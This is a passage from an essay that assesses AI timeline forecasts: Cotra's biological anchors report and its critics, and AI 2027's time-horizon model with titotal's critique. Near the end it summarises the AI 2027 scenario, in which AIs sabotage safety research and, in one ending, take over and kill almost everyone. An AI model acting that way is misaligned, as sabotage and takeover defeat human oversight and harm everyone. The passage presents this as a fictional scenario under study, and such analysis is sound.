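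Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Training adjusts a huge set of internal numbers by trial and error, and Cotra thought a brain-sized AI would have about 10¹⁵ of them, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. The computation needed also depends on how long it takes to tell whether the AI did well, which may be a second for a task like playing a slot machine or ten years for one like starting a company. Cotra didn't know how long a delay to assume, so she made three estimates, and added three more from other comparisons with biology.

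| Comparison | Reasoning | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized AI, short tasks | It learns how it did within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized AI, medium tasks | Within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized AI, long tasks | Within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ operations a second for the 10⁹ seconds or so of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | 10²⁰ animals, each doing 10⁵ operations a second, for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
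| Genome | An AI with as many internal numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |

The evolution estimate treats every animal that ever lived as a nematode, a tiny worm, because other animals hardly change the total. The weights on the six estimates add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

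She then estimated how fast developers would close the gap. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that. She expected a dollar to buy twice as much computation every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. As yearly factors these are about 1.41, 1.32 and 1.32, so effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year. The wait is then:

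years = ln(needed / available) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The formula gives the number of times developers must multiply what they have by the yearly growth factor to reach what they need. If they need 1,000 times what they have, and what they have grows tenfold a year, they wait three years.

Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ operations. Cotra's full estimates were somewhat higher than the round figures in the table, and Alexander later put the whole gap at about a factor of 10¹². At 2.5-fold growth per year, closing that gap takes 30 years (ln 10¹² / ln 2.5 = 27.6 / 0.92), which gives a date of 2050.

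Her actual model used probability distributions for the computation needed, and it capped spending and algorithmic progress. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These results depended heavily on her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036 for her aggressive settings, and a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036 for her conservative ones.

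Some mistakes change the formula's date more than others. If an AI turned out to need 1,000 times more computation than Cotra thought, it would arrive only about seven and a half years later at her growth rate, whereas a mistake about the growth rate compounds every year.

### Why Yudkowsky rejected the method

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long dialogue with imaginary opponents, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that better numbers would not fix the report, because its parameters described a way of building AI that nobody would end up using.

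Yudkowsky's main precedent was a 1988 prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computation. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky argued that Cotra couldn't know what would replace huge training runs, just as Moravec couldn't have known that later AI would use them.

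He also compared computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thought they used computation just as differently.

Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving of the computing power required could represent the invention of a new method. He applied her rate to the past and reckoned it implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with 50 times its computing power. He found this absurd because neural networks more than a few layers deep barely worked in 2006.

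Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, answered with figures from computer chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By that measure hardware mattered more. But software matters far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs couldn't make good use of the extra computing power. The measured speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the task, and that dependence later turned out to be the report's biggest problem.

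Yudkowsky's best-known jibe was that 2050 fitted "Platt's law", the half-joking rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. This is one of his weaker arguments, since Moravec's forecast was 22 years ahead, as was one Ray Kurzweil made in 2001. Matthew Barnett's trend line through past forecasts didn't match the rule well either.

### A bound can fail too

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the usual criticisms of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He wrote that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI in the way the report supposed, and that computing power probably wasn't the only obstacle. Climate modellers, as he understood them, try to include every major factor and find the most likely temperature. Cotra had left out factors that everyone knew would matter, so he didn't think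 her model could identify the most likely year.

He thought it could still give a soft upper bound. If the expensive, brute-force way of training an AI would work, then by the time a company can afford it, somebody will probably have used it or found something cheaper. The couple saving for a flat can reason the same way, since a pay rise or an inheritance would only bring their date forward. They can sensibly say "probably within five years" without believing they will save exactly £500 every month.

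Karnofsky attached probabilities to his bounds, and also said how far someone could disagree before he had trouble seeing their point of view.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Cotra projected that developers in 2060 could afford almost any training run that anyone had imagined might be needed. By 2100, they could afford to repeat all the computation animals had done during evolution.

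This reasoning assumes that the brute-force method would work at all, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He guessed that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level of a future GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 with the same broad approach, but they also changed how they train the models, so their success doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

But Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent pointed out that if brute force might fail, AI could arrive later than Cotra's date as well as earlier, so Yudkowsky could not call her estimate uninformative and also use it to show that the date was too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that." He maintained that the method gave very little information about when AI would arrive, and said that he expected it before 2050 for separate reasons.

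Bounding is one of Epstein's reasons to build a model, and a bound can still be tested. If 2100 comes without transformative AI, someone who gave it a one-in-three chance of arriving by then will have assigned twice as much probability to that outcome as Karnofsky did. This would be evidence against his bound, but it would be weak and come far too late to help anyone.

Loose bounds are also too easy to satisfy. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, "probably no later than 2060" will have been right, but so will "probably no later than 2500". A forecaster who wants credit for a bound needs to show that it ruled out something people believed. Karnofsky's bound did, because many people outside AI assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

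We will be able to test the early end of Karnofsky's range sooner. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. By February 2026, Alexander was describing a discussion in which serious forecasts ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so a view that Karnofsky had found hard to understand had become ordinary. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, Karnofsky's upper bounds will have held, but a reader who used his range to dismiss early dates will have made a serious mistake.

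Some of the report's inputs can already be checked. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) compares Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 with predictions made in 2022 by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. They expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. A comment on Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. If that is right, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of two and a half, and the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low by a factor of more than ten.

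Cotra had already discussed soft bounds in the report itself, so Karnofsky did not invent that use of it after people attacked the date. But Cotra concluded that other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable training data, could make the date later, and she recommended reading her result as a rough central estimate. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called the method the best available "best guess estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive. Readers who took 2052 as a prediction therefore had support from both of them. The model could supply either a bound or a central estimate, but only the central estimate depended on the growth rate being about right.

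### How the growth rate moved the date

Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten that the structure of Cotra's model had held up. He pointed out that AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and that better algorithms had acted much like extra computing power. Even the strange comparisons had little effect on the forecast date, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the comparison that assumes a brain-sized AI and medium-length tasks gives almost the same date.

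He blamed the late date on the parameter for the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more useful each year, but Epoch AI's later data showed a yearly gain of 200%, a factor of 3.0. The computation in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 3.6 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives a yearly growth factor of 10.7 for effective compute, allowing for rounding. The table applies the formula to the same gap of twelve factors of ten, starting in 2020.

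| Assumptions | Computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's for after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 30 years | 2050 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's figure for algorithms | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 16 years | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's figures for both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 years | 2032 |

The growth factor alone moves the date by 18 years, without any change to what Cotra believed about brains, worms or genomes. (Alexander gives her expected growth as 3.6 times a year, but over the whole period that would have produced a date of about 2042. The 2.5 in the table follows from her own assumptions, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's model.)

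Cotra had taken her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a famous system from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation, which meant that the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on an image-recognition test but not on a transformative AI that didn't exist yet.

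This was reasonable but wrong by a wide margin. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and there had been signs of this in Christiano's chess figures. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. Even if Cotra had used the study's rate unchanged, it was only a 1.7-fold improvement a year, and the formula would have given 2044.

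Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Alexander praised her for saying so but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. Nostalgebraist's earlier critique had mentioned the same weakness in passing.

It is less obvious why nobody found the problem by varying the inputs. In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and was struck that the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But his changes partly cancelled out, because he assumed faster algorithmic progress but also a slower fall in the price of computation and a lower limit on spending. He would have learned more by changing one input at a time. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the related criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because she used single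 values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation where she could have used distributions.

Alexander's account makes the model look a little too easy to correct. He reports that Davidson's extension of it gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. But when Crox changed only the growth rates, the date moved from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of several thousand, because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He admits that this figure is hard to ground in data.

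The new growth rate is also uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a much faster fall in the compute needed to match an existing AI. One commenter on the post thought 60 was too high for that measure but 3 was too low. Progress at the frontier may be slower than catch-up progress, so a catch-up estimate can't simply replace the 3.0 in the table.

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the verdict that Cotra was twenty years too late also rests on comparing her forecast with other forecasts. She defined transformative AI as AI that, if used wherever it was profitable, would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year. Many of the newer forecasts concern AI that matches people at most work, which could come well before growth like that, so some of the twenty-year gap may come from comparing dates for different events. The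 evidence that she misjudged how fast computation would grow and algorithms would improve is much firmer, because people have measured what happened to both since 2020.

### Whether the answer came first

Some readers thought Alexander had not been critical enough of the report. One critic compared it to estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying five rough guesses. If each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. This works only if each guess has some connection to the quantity it estimates. The critic thought the nematodes showed that Cotra's way of generating guesses had lost that connection, and that averaging in more sensible guesses couldn't fix this.

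The critic also disputed the claim that no new approach had appeared. From 2024, developers improved AI by letting it work longer on each question, which made the size of the training run less important. By one estimate, GPT-5 took little more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thought this change was too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

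If every improvement that doesn't come from more computation counts as algorithmic progress, no discovery could disprove the claim that computation and algorithms explain AI's improvement. Cotra's defenders may be right to call the new technique algorithmic progress, but to make the claim testable, they would need to say in advance what kind of discovery would not fit it.

A reader of the retrospective suggested that social pressure may have largely settled the answer beforehand, so that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader meant the motivated thinking that most people do, not dishonesty.

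Alexander answered that he believed this less after looking into the details. The Hernandez and Brown study was practically the only one available, so Cotra had little choice of figure, and most of her other inputs were about right. The reader pointed out that in 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 after making about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She had also said that these changes came largely from further thought and conversation, not from events.

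The reader seems to be right that the model allowed a wide range of dates, since Cotra's own settings produced medians fifty years apart. The date therefore partly reflected her judgement, and readers couldn't treat the calculation as independent support for it. This doesn't show that social pressure decided which settings she used.

Daniel Kokotajlo's experience is evidence for both sides. Before he led the writing of AI 2027, he replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate, and he recalls getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone who could get either 2030 or 2050 from the same method didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round. If so, he learned from the model's structure while rejecting its date, as the understanding defence says people can. But the structure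 didn't determine which inputs he should believe, and someone with worse judgement could have learned just as much about the spreadsheet and arrived at 2090.

The same reader thought forecasters should spend less effort on dates and more on what advanced AI will be like. People living before the industrial revolution would have gained more from working out which industries it would change first than from guessing when it would start. This is probably good advice for someone designing safety research or labour laws. It is less useful to a funder deciding whether to start a research programme that needs twenty years to produce anything, because that decision requires at least a bound on the date.

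People disagree about how much Cotra's date influenced funders. In a 2025 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed Open Philanthropy and its allies had let badly founded timelines control their funding, and he invited people to contradict him. Some people who knew the organisation disagreed with him. One replied that many staff had expected transformative AI in less than thirty years, and that most of the AI safety funding had probably gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the people closest to the report didn't simply plan around its median.

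Readers further from the report were easier to mislead, because the median was simple to remember and repeat. Someone who relied on the median would have expected better algorithms to make a given amount of computation nearly four times as useful between 2020 and 2025. At Epoch AI's rate, it became about 240 times as useful. But someone who remembered only Karnofsky's claim that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would already have had a reason to start preparing.

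## AI 2027: forecast, exercise or both

After putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet, Daniel Kokotajlo led a very different kind of forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which tells the story of the next few years month by month. The project published it in April 2025 with five research supplements, including a model of when AI would learn to do an AI company's coding. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

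The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they speed up its work on algorithms by 50%, and in early 2027 China steals a copy of its best AI. OpenBrain has superhuman coders by March 2027. Later that year staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company does not slow down. By the end of 2027 its AIs far outperform people at every kind of mental work, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the other ending the company slows down and the American AIs turn out to be trustworthy, though a few people end up with most of the power.

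AI 2027 gives its goal on the front page as "predictive accuracy". The authors called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go, but thought it was still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a war over Taiwan. They wrote that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right.

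AI 2027 therefore claimed both purposes from the start, and critics can't fairly accuse the team of inventing the second when the date came under attack. But under the rule that Bruce Edmonds and his colleagues proposed, the team owed readers a justification for each purpose. Kokotajlo has put more weight on prediction. He told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. On a podcast for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, he said that the real future would probably differ from the scenario in many ways, but that this scenario seemed the most likely to the team.

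The year in the title of AI 2027 was chosen before the team built its timelines model. It was Kokotajlo's median when the project began in 2024, because he thought AIs were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train them on those. Lifland told AXRP that the team built the model late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They used the model mainly to explain their reasoning. They had finished the forecast of computing power much earlier, and used it more or less directly in the plot.

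A model that people build after choosing a date is weak evidence for that date, because they may stop looking for mistakes once the model produces it. But working on the AI 2027 model did change co-author Lifland's forecast. His median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 in the year before publication, partly because of that work.

### Adding up the doublings

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two models. The simpler one extends METR's time horizons until they reach the length of task that a superhuman coder could handle, which Lifland put at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the best result for a public AI in March 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and the roughly three and a half months it found for the period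 since 2024.

The forecasters then had to decide how long later doublings would take. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they all take equally long, which is exponential growth, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% longer than the one before. He gave the remaining 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and speeds everything up to account for AI's help with research.

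titotal worked out what the shrinking doublings imply. They take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on, so the time needed for n doublings is:

t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n gets, the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The same calculation gives the horizon t months after the start:

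H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The bracket reaches zero at 45 months and is negative after that. When titotal calculated the horizon in 2030, the result included the square root of a negative number.

If the threshold is one month of human work, or 167 hours, an AI that can handle 15-minute tasks would need 9.4 doublings to reach it, because 167 hours is 668 times as long as 15 minutes. An AI that could only handle 15-nanosecond tasks would need 45.2 doublings.

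| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 203 months | 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times further back adds more than 13 years to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but only about 16 months if each doubling is faster than the last. A Reddit user had tried the nanosecond start in the full simulation, which includes other adjustments. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

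AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) answers this by arguing that the speed of a doubling depends on how capable AIs already are. If AIs still had 15-nanosecond horizons, those horizons would be doubling far more slowly than every 4.5 months, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. On the same curve, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years.

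This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, because titotal had changed one number but not another that should have changed with it. But it doesn't address the shrinkage itself. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is the length of the first doubling divided by the shrinkage, so it is 90 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last and 30 months if each is 15% shorter. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, so its range of dates left out one of the biggest uncertainties. Lifland added a range for the shrinkage in his next version.

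The algebra also shows that Lifland's threshold comes more than two years after Jurkovic's if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight months after if each doubling takes less time than the last. So if horizons grow in the second way, people who disagree wildly about what a superhuman coder must be able to do should still expect one at about the same time. This conclusion holds whatever the date, but like those about φ + λ, it is conditional. Its value depends on whether there is any reason to believe that horizons grow this way.

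### Why doublings might get shorter

AI 2027's main reason for expecting growth in time horizons to speed up is that a sufficiently advanced AI should have an infinite horizon. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. If an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, there is no length at which it starts to fail, so its horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must come faster at some point.

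titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, since it seems to describe a task that would take a person for ever. The two sides were partly using different definitions. If the horizon measures how hard a task is in itself, there will always be something too hard for any AI. If it measures only whether the AI can match people, an infinite horizon is much less strange. The authors seem to be right on their own definition. But this argument shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually, and they needed it to bend by about 2027.

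Their other reason is that doubling the length of the tasks a programmer can finish takes fewer new skills when the tasks are already long. A programmer who moves from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly has to learn more facts and tricks, but someone who can already finish a 1,000-year project needs little more to finish a 2,000-year one, because both depend on planning, breaking up the work and noticing mistakes. The 10% figure implies that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes about 63% as long as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

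titotal doubted this even for people, and doubted it more for AIs. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a year's job needs someone with years of experience. AIs learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

Lifland later tried to test the 10% against his own intuition. He estimated how hard various jumps would be without first checking what his answers implied. Each doubling came out about 7% easier than the one before when he compared jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks, and about 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. With little else to go on, he kept a figure of 8% for the next model, because 30% fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive.

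### Six curves through the same points

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the curve with shrinking doublings, and the other sped up more gently. There were only 11 data points, and the two curves fitted them almost equally well. By 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

The critique ends with six curves. Each has a story about why it might be right, and some have an excuse for ignoring data points that don't fit.

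| Story behind the curve | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter, and the earliest AIs were too weak to count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's shrinking doublings, plus AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gently, as it has since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
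| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| The latest burst runs out, and horizons level off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and didn't consider them equally likely. Five of the six put superhuman coders within about ten years, because they all assume that some recent trend will continue. (Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the first two.) The ten-hour ceiling in the last one was arbitrary, and titotal argued that nobody can work out such a ceiling from data that haven't yet begun to level off.

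The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. So both sides accept that the data don't determine the curve. titotal concludes that a forecaster who picks a narrow range of possibilities needs strong evidence for it. The authors conclude that forecasters have to use judgement as well as data, and should write down their judgements. These conclusions are compatible unless forecasters present their judgement as if it came from the data.

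### What titotal objected to

titotal's position is easy to mistake for a general attack on speculative modelling. But the critique says in so many words, "I'm not against people making shoddy toy models", and calls them a useful intellectual exercise. titotal has no objection to science fiction about AI either, and had already written a scenario of their own in response to the AI Futures Project's contest. The fault, on this view, was to treat a toy model as rigorous research, attach it to a short story and promote the pair on podcasts until people based life decisions on them. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that it would be just as shaky and would only make people overconfident.

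Some of the evidence for this charge came from the second model, which the forecasters preferred. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had also tested people. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicted that AIs would match the best humans in 2026. They then estimated how long AIs would take to overcome further obstacles, such as working in very large codebases.

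titotal read the simulation's code and found that it didn't contain the fitted curve. The simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen, and Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031. The authors replied that the fit had informed those choices and that the ranges were in the write-up. titotal had missed the ranges at first and corrected the critique. But the authors agreed that the write-up hadn't made the adjustment clear. A reader who saw a curve through data points could easily have thought that the forecast came from it.

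A graph on the website had a similar problem. Its caption said each doubling of the time horizon got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the steeply rising curve came from a separate, simpler calculation. Lifland told titotal that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had posted versions with new AIs added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. The authors apologised, and later found a bug in the graph as well. They pointed out that the real model predicted slower growth for 2025, so plotting its curve instead would have made the new results look even better for them. That is a fair defence against a charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't answer the complaint that readers were judging the model by a curve it hadn't produced.

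### The authors' reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland maintained that their model was flawed but the least bad one available. In the December response they wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", using "vibes" to mean unaided intuition. They also said that publishing the model let others see where their estimates came from, criticise them and build on them.

The AI 2027 forecasters had offered to pay for criticism, and they gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. One of the errors concerned how much AI speeds up research. The model assumes that AI already makes research 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Lifland had meant the extra speed to grow by equal ratios, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 times the normal speed at the halfway point. The code applied the ratios to the whole multiplier instead, which gives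 3.06, so the simulated AIs sped up research far too much too early. titotal had noticed a problem by running the model backwards, and fixing the bug made the median forecast nine months later.

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors called such revisions normal in a young field and noted that 30% is still a lot. Both points are reasonable, but readers who had treated the original output as a research finding had relied on a median more than two years earlier than the corrected one.

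The episode supports one part of the understanding defence. A physicist working in spare time could find the bug because the assumptions were in 300 lines of public code, which would have been impossible if Kokotajlo had kept them in his head. Outsiders can use such code to check whether a model contradicts itself, its authors' stated beliefs or the existing data, but not whether doublings will keep getting shorter.

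In an exchange with Johnson, Lifland set out the case for publishing as a numbered argument and asked which step Johnson rejected:

1. It is important to forecast when AGI will arrive.
2. A forecast that takes account of every important factor has to use intuition to estimate several of its parameters.
3. It is still important to try, and to publish the results, because this improves public understanding and shows the forecasters' reasoning more clearly than a vague justification would.
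4. So it is good and important to make and publish models like this one.

Johnson didn't object to publishing, but he complained that the authors had left the shrinking doublings to the supplements even though they largely determined the result. He thought the authors should have put them at the front and shown what happened without them. Another commenter objected to the third step, arguing that forecasters get almost no feedback on events this unusual, so there is little reason to trust their intuition to settle on an exact number. The commenter thought that someone who can't say why a median should be 40 and not 50 should report both.

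This is a good argument for publishing the model, and titotal could accept nearly all of it. But it doesn't address how confidently to present the model, which was titotal's main complaint. The front page had its warning about an impossible task, but the timelines forecast had nothing as explicit until December 2025, when the authors added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated over such a note during the summer because it might lead people outside the field to dismiss the forecast as useless, though he said this might be motivated reasoning.

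Clearer labels would have had a limited effect. When the team later put a new model online, the front page showed results for Lifland's parameters, with his name beside the graphs, but journalists still reported the results as Kokotajlo's.

### Drawing the curve by hand

Most of this argument was about which equation to use, but the blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, asked what the equation was for. A forecaster can think hard and make up some numbers, or think hard, build a model and put made-up numbers into it. The second kind of forecast is harder to argue with, even though its numbers are also made up.

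In dynomight's view, a simulation is better than intuition when people understand the rules that govern something and those rules interact in complicated ways. Both are true of the climate, and no one can work through the effects of clouds, oceans and ice in their head. But a modeller who wanted to predict how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105 would have to simulate most of world politics. A sensible person might instead note that the number rose by nine in 80 years, guess about 18, and adjust from there.

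AI progress could in principle suit a simulation, with separate variables for money, chips and algorithms. But AI 2027's simpler model mostly just extended one line on a graph. So dynomight plotted METR's data and drew 50 plausible curves over it by hand.

| Result | One-month horizon | One-year horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that get there by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
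| Median | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

The last column is easy to misread. The percentiles seem to cover only the curves that reach the horizon at all, because 90% of all the curves can't have reached it by 2045 if only 54% reach it by 2050. Counting all 50 curves would put the median for ten years after 2045.

The main advantage of dynomight's drawing is that no reader would mistake it for a discovery. Drawing the forecast by hand might also have prevented the original model's oddest feature, a line that goes straight up to infinity, because anyone who draws such a line can see what they are assuming. But a drawing can't show what follows from an assumption. If investment in chips slows down in the 2030s, someone drawing the line has to guess how much to bend it, whereas someone using a model with a separate variable for chips can calculate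 the effect.

titotal warned against taking that route too far, because 11 data points can't support a model with nine or more parameters. The authors answered that they would have to allow for the extra factors anyway, and would rather do it in the open. Their answer is sound if the purpose is to show their reasoning. If the purpose is a more accurate date, titotal has the better of it, because each guessed parameter gives forecasters another chance to arrive at the date they already expected.

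The blogger dynomight thought the mathematics made AI 2027 seem weaker than it was, because critics could keep attacking technical details that the main argument didn't need. In dynomight's view, if an AI that can do a year's work means AGI is close, then AGI is close unless the length of tasks AIs can complete, as measured by METR, stops growing so fast.

### What the story adds

The story needs a separate defence, because correcting the model does not strengthen it. Lifland said that people often talked about an AI takeover without working through how one would happen. A concrete scenario lets others dispute it event by event. Its writers must also answer questions they could otherwise skip, such as who controls the AI, what rival countries know and when the government finds out.

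The theft in AI 2027 is a good example of a problem that a graph of time horizons would not have raised. OpenBrain's AI makes its research 50% faster, so a rival that steals the AI can do research nearly 50% faster too. The better AI gets at AI research, the more it is worth stealing, but OpenBrain still has only the security of an ordinary technology company. Readers can check this reasoning without believing that the theft will happen in 2027, and a company could act on it by improving its security early.

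AI 2027 is also open about where its method changes. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends. In 2027 of the scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development, and AI 2027 says that progress over the rest of that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster than described. The scenario stays about as detailed from then on, although this is where the forecast is least reliable and the plot most dramatic.

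Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, made a different objection, which would apply even if the forecast were accurate. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that forecasts help create the future they describe. Her example was venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money that helps it win. The host added that a government that assumes a rival wants to escalate will read each of the rival's moves as escalation, and its response may bring about the conflict it feared.

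AI 2027 could plausibly lead a reader to conclude that an AI race with China is inevitable and that the sensible thing is to win it. JD Vance, the American vice-president, later said he had read the story. Huang also thought it made readers feel helpless, because the outcome depends on one committee's vote, and a friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found it discouraging. She would have preferred AI 2027 to explain what drives AI progress and where people could change its direction.

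Kokotajlo told Huang that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have enough influence to do so. They planned to publish recommendations later, which he thought would make more sense once people understood where things were heading. He also thought a broad public debate was better than leaving the matter to a few powerful people. Huang replied that Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited and published the forecast and the recommendations together.

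A frightening forecast can also prevent what it describes, as the authors hoped AI 2027 would. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger here, and either one makes the forecast harder to test. If governments slow AI down because they have read AI 2027, superintelligence will not arrive on schedule, even if the authors were right about how it would have happened.

Lifland thinks the story gave newcomers to AI safety a clearer picture of the danger, and that many readers rightly concluded that AI could advance quickly. But he was disappointed that the name led people to focus on the year more than the team expected, and that few produced good alternative scenarios or other work that built on the story. Starting that kind of discussion was one of the stated aims, so this is some evidence that the exercise was less successful than the size of its audience suggests.

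### The model since December 2025

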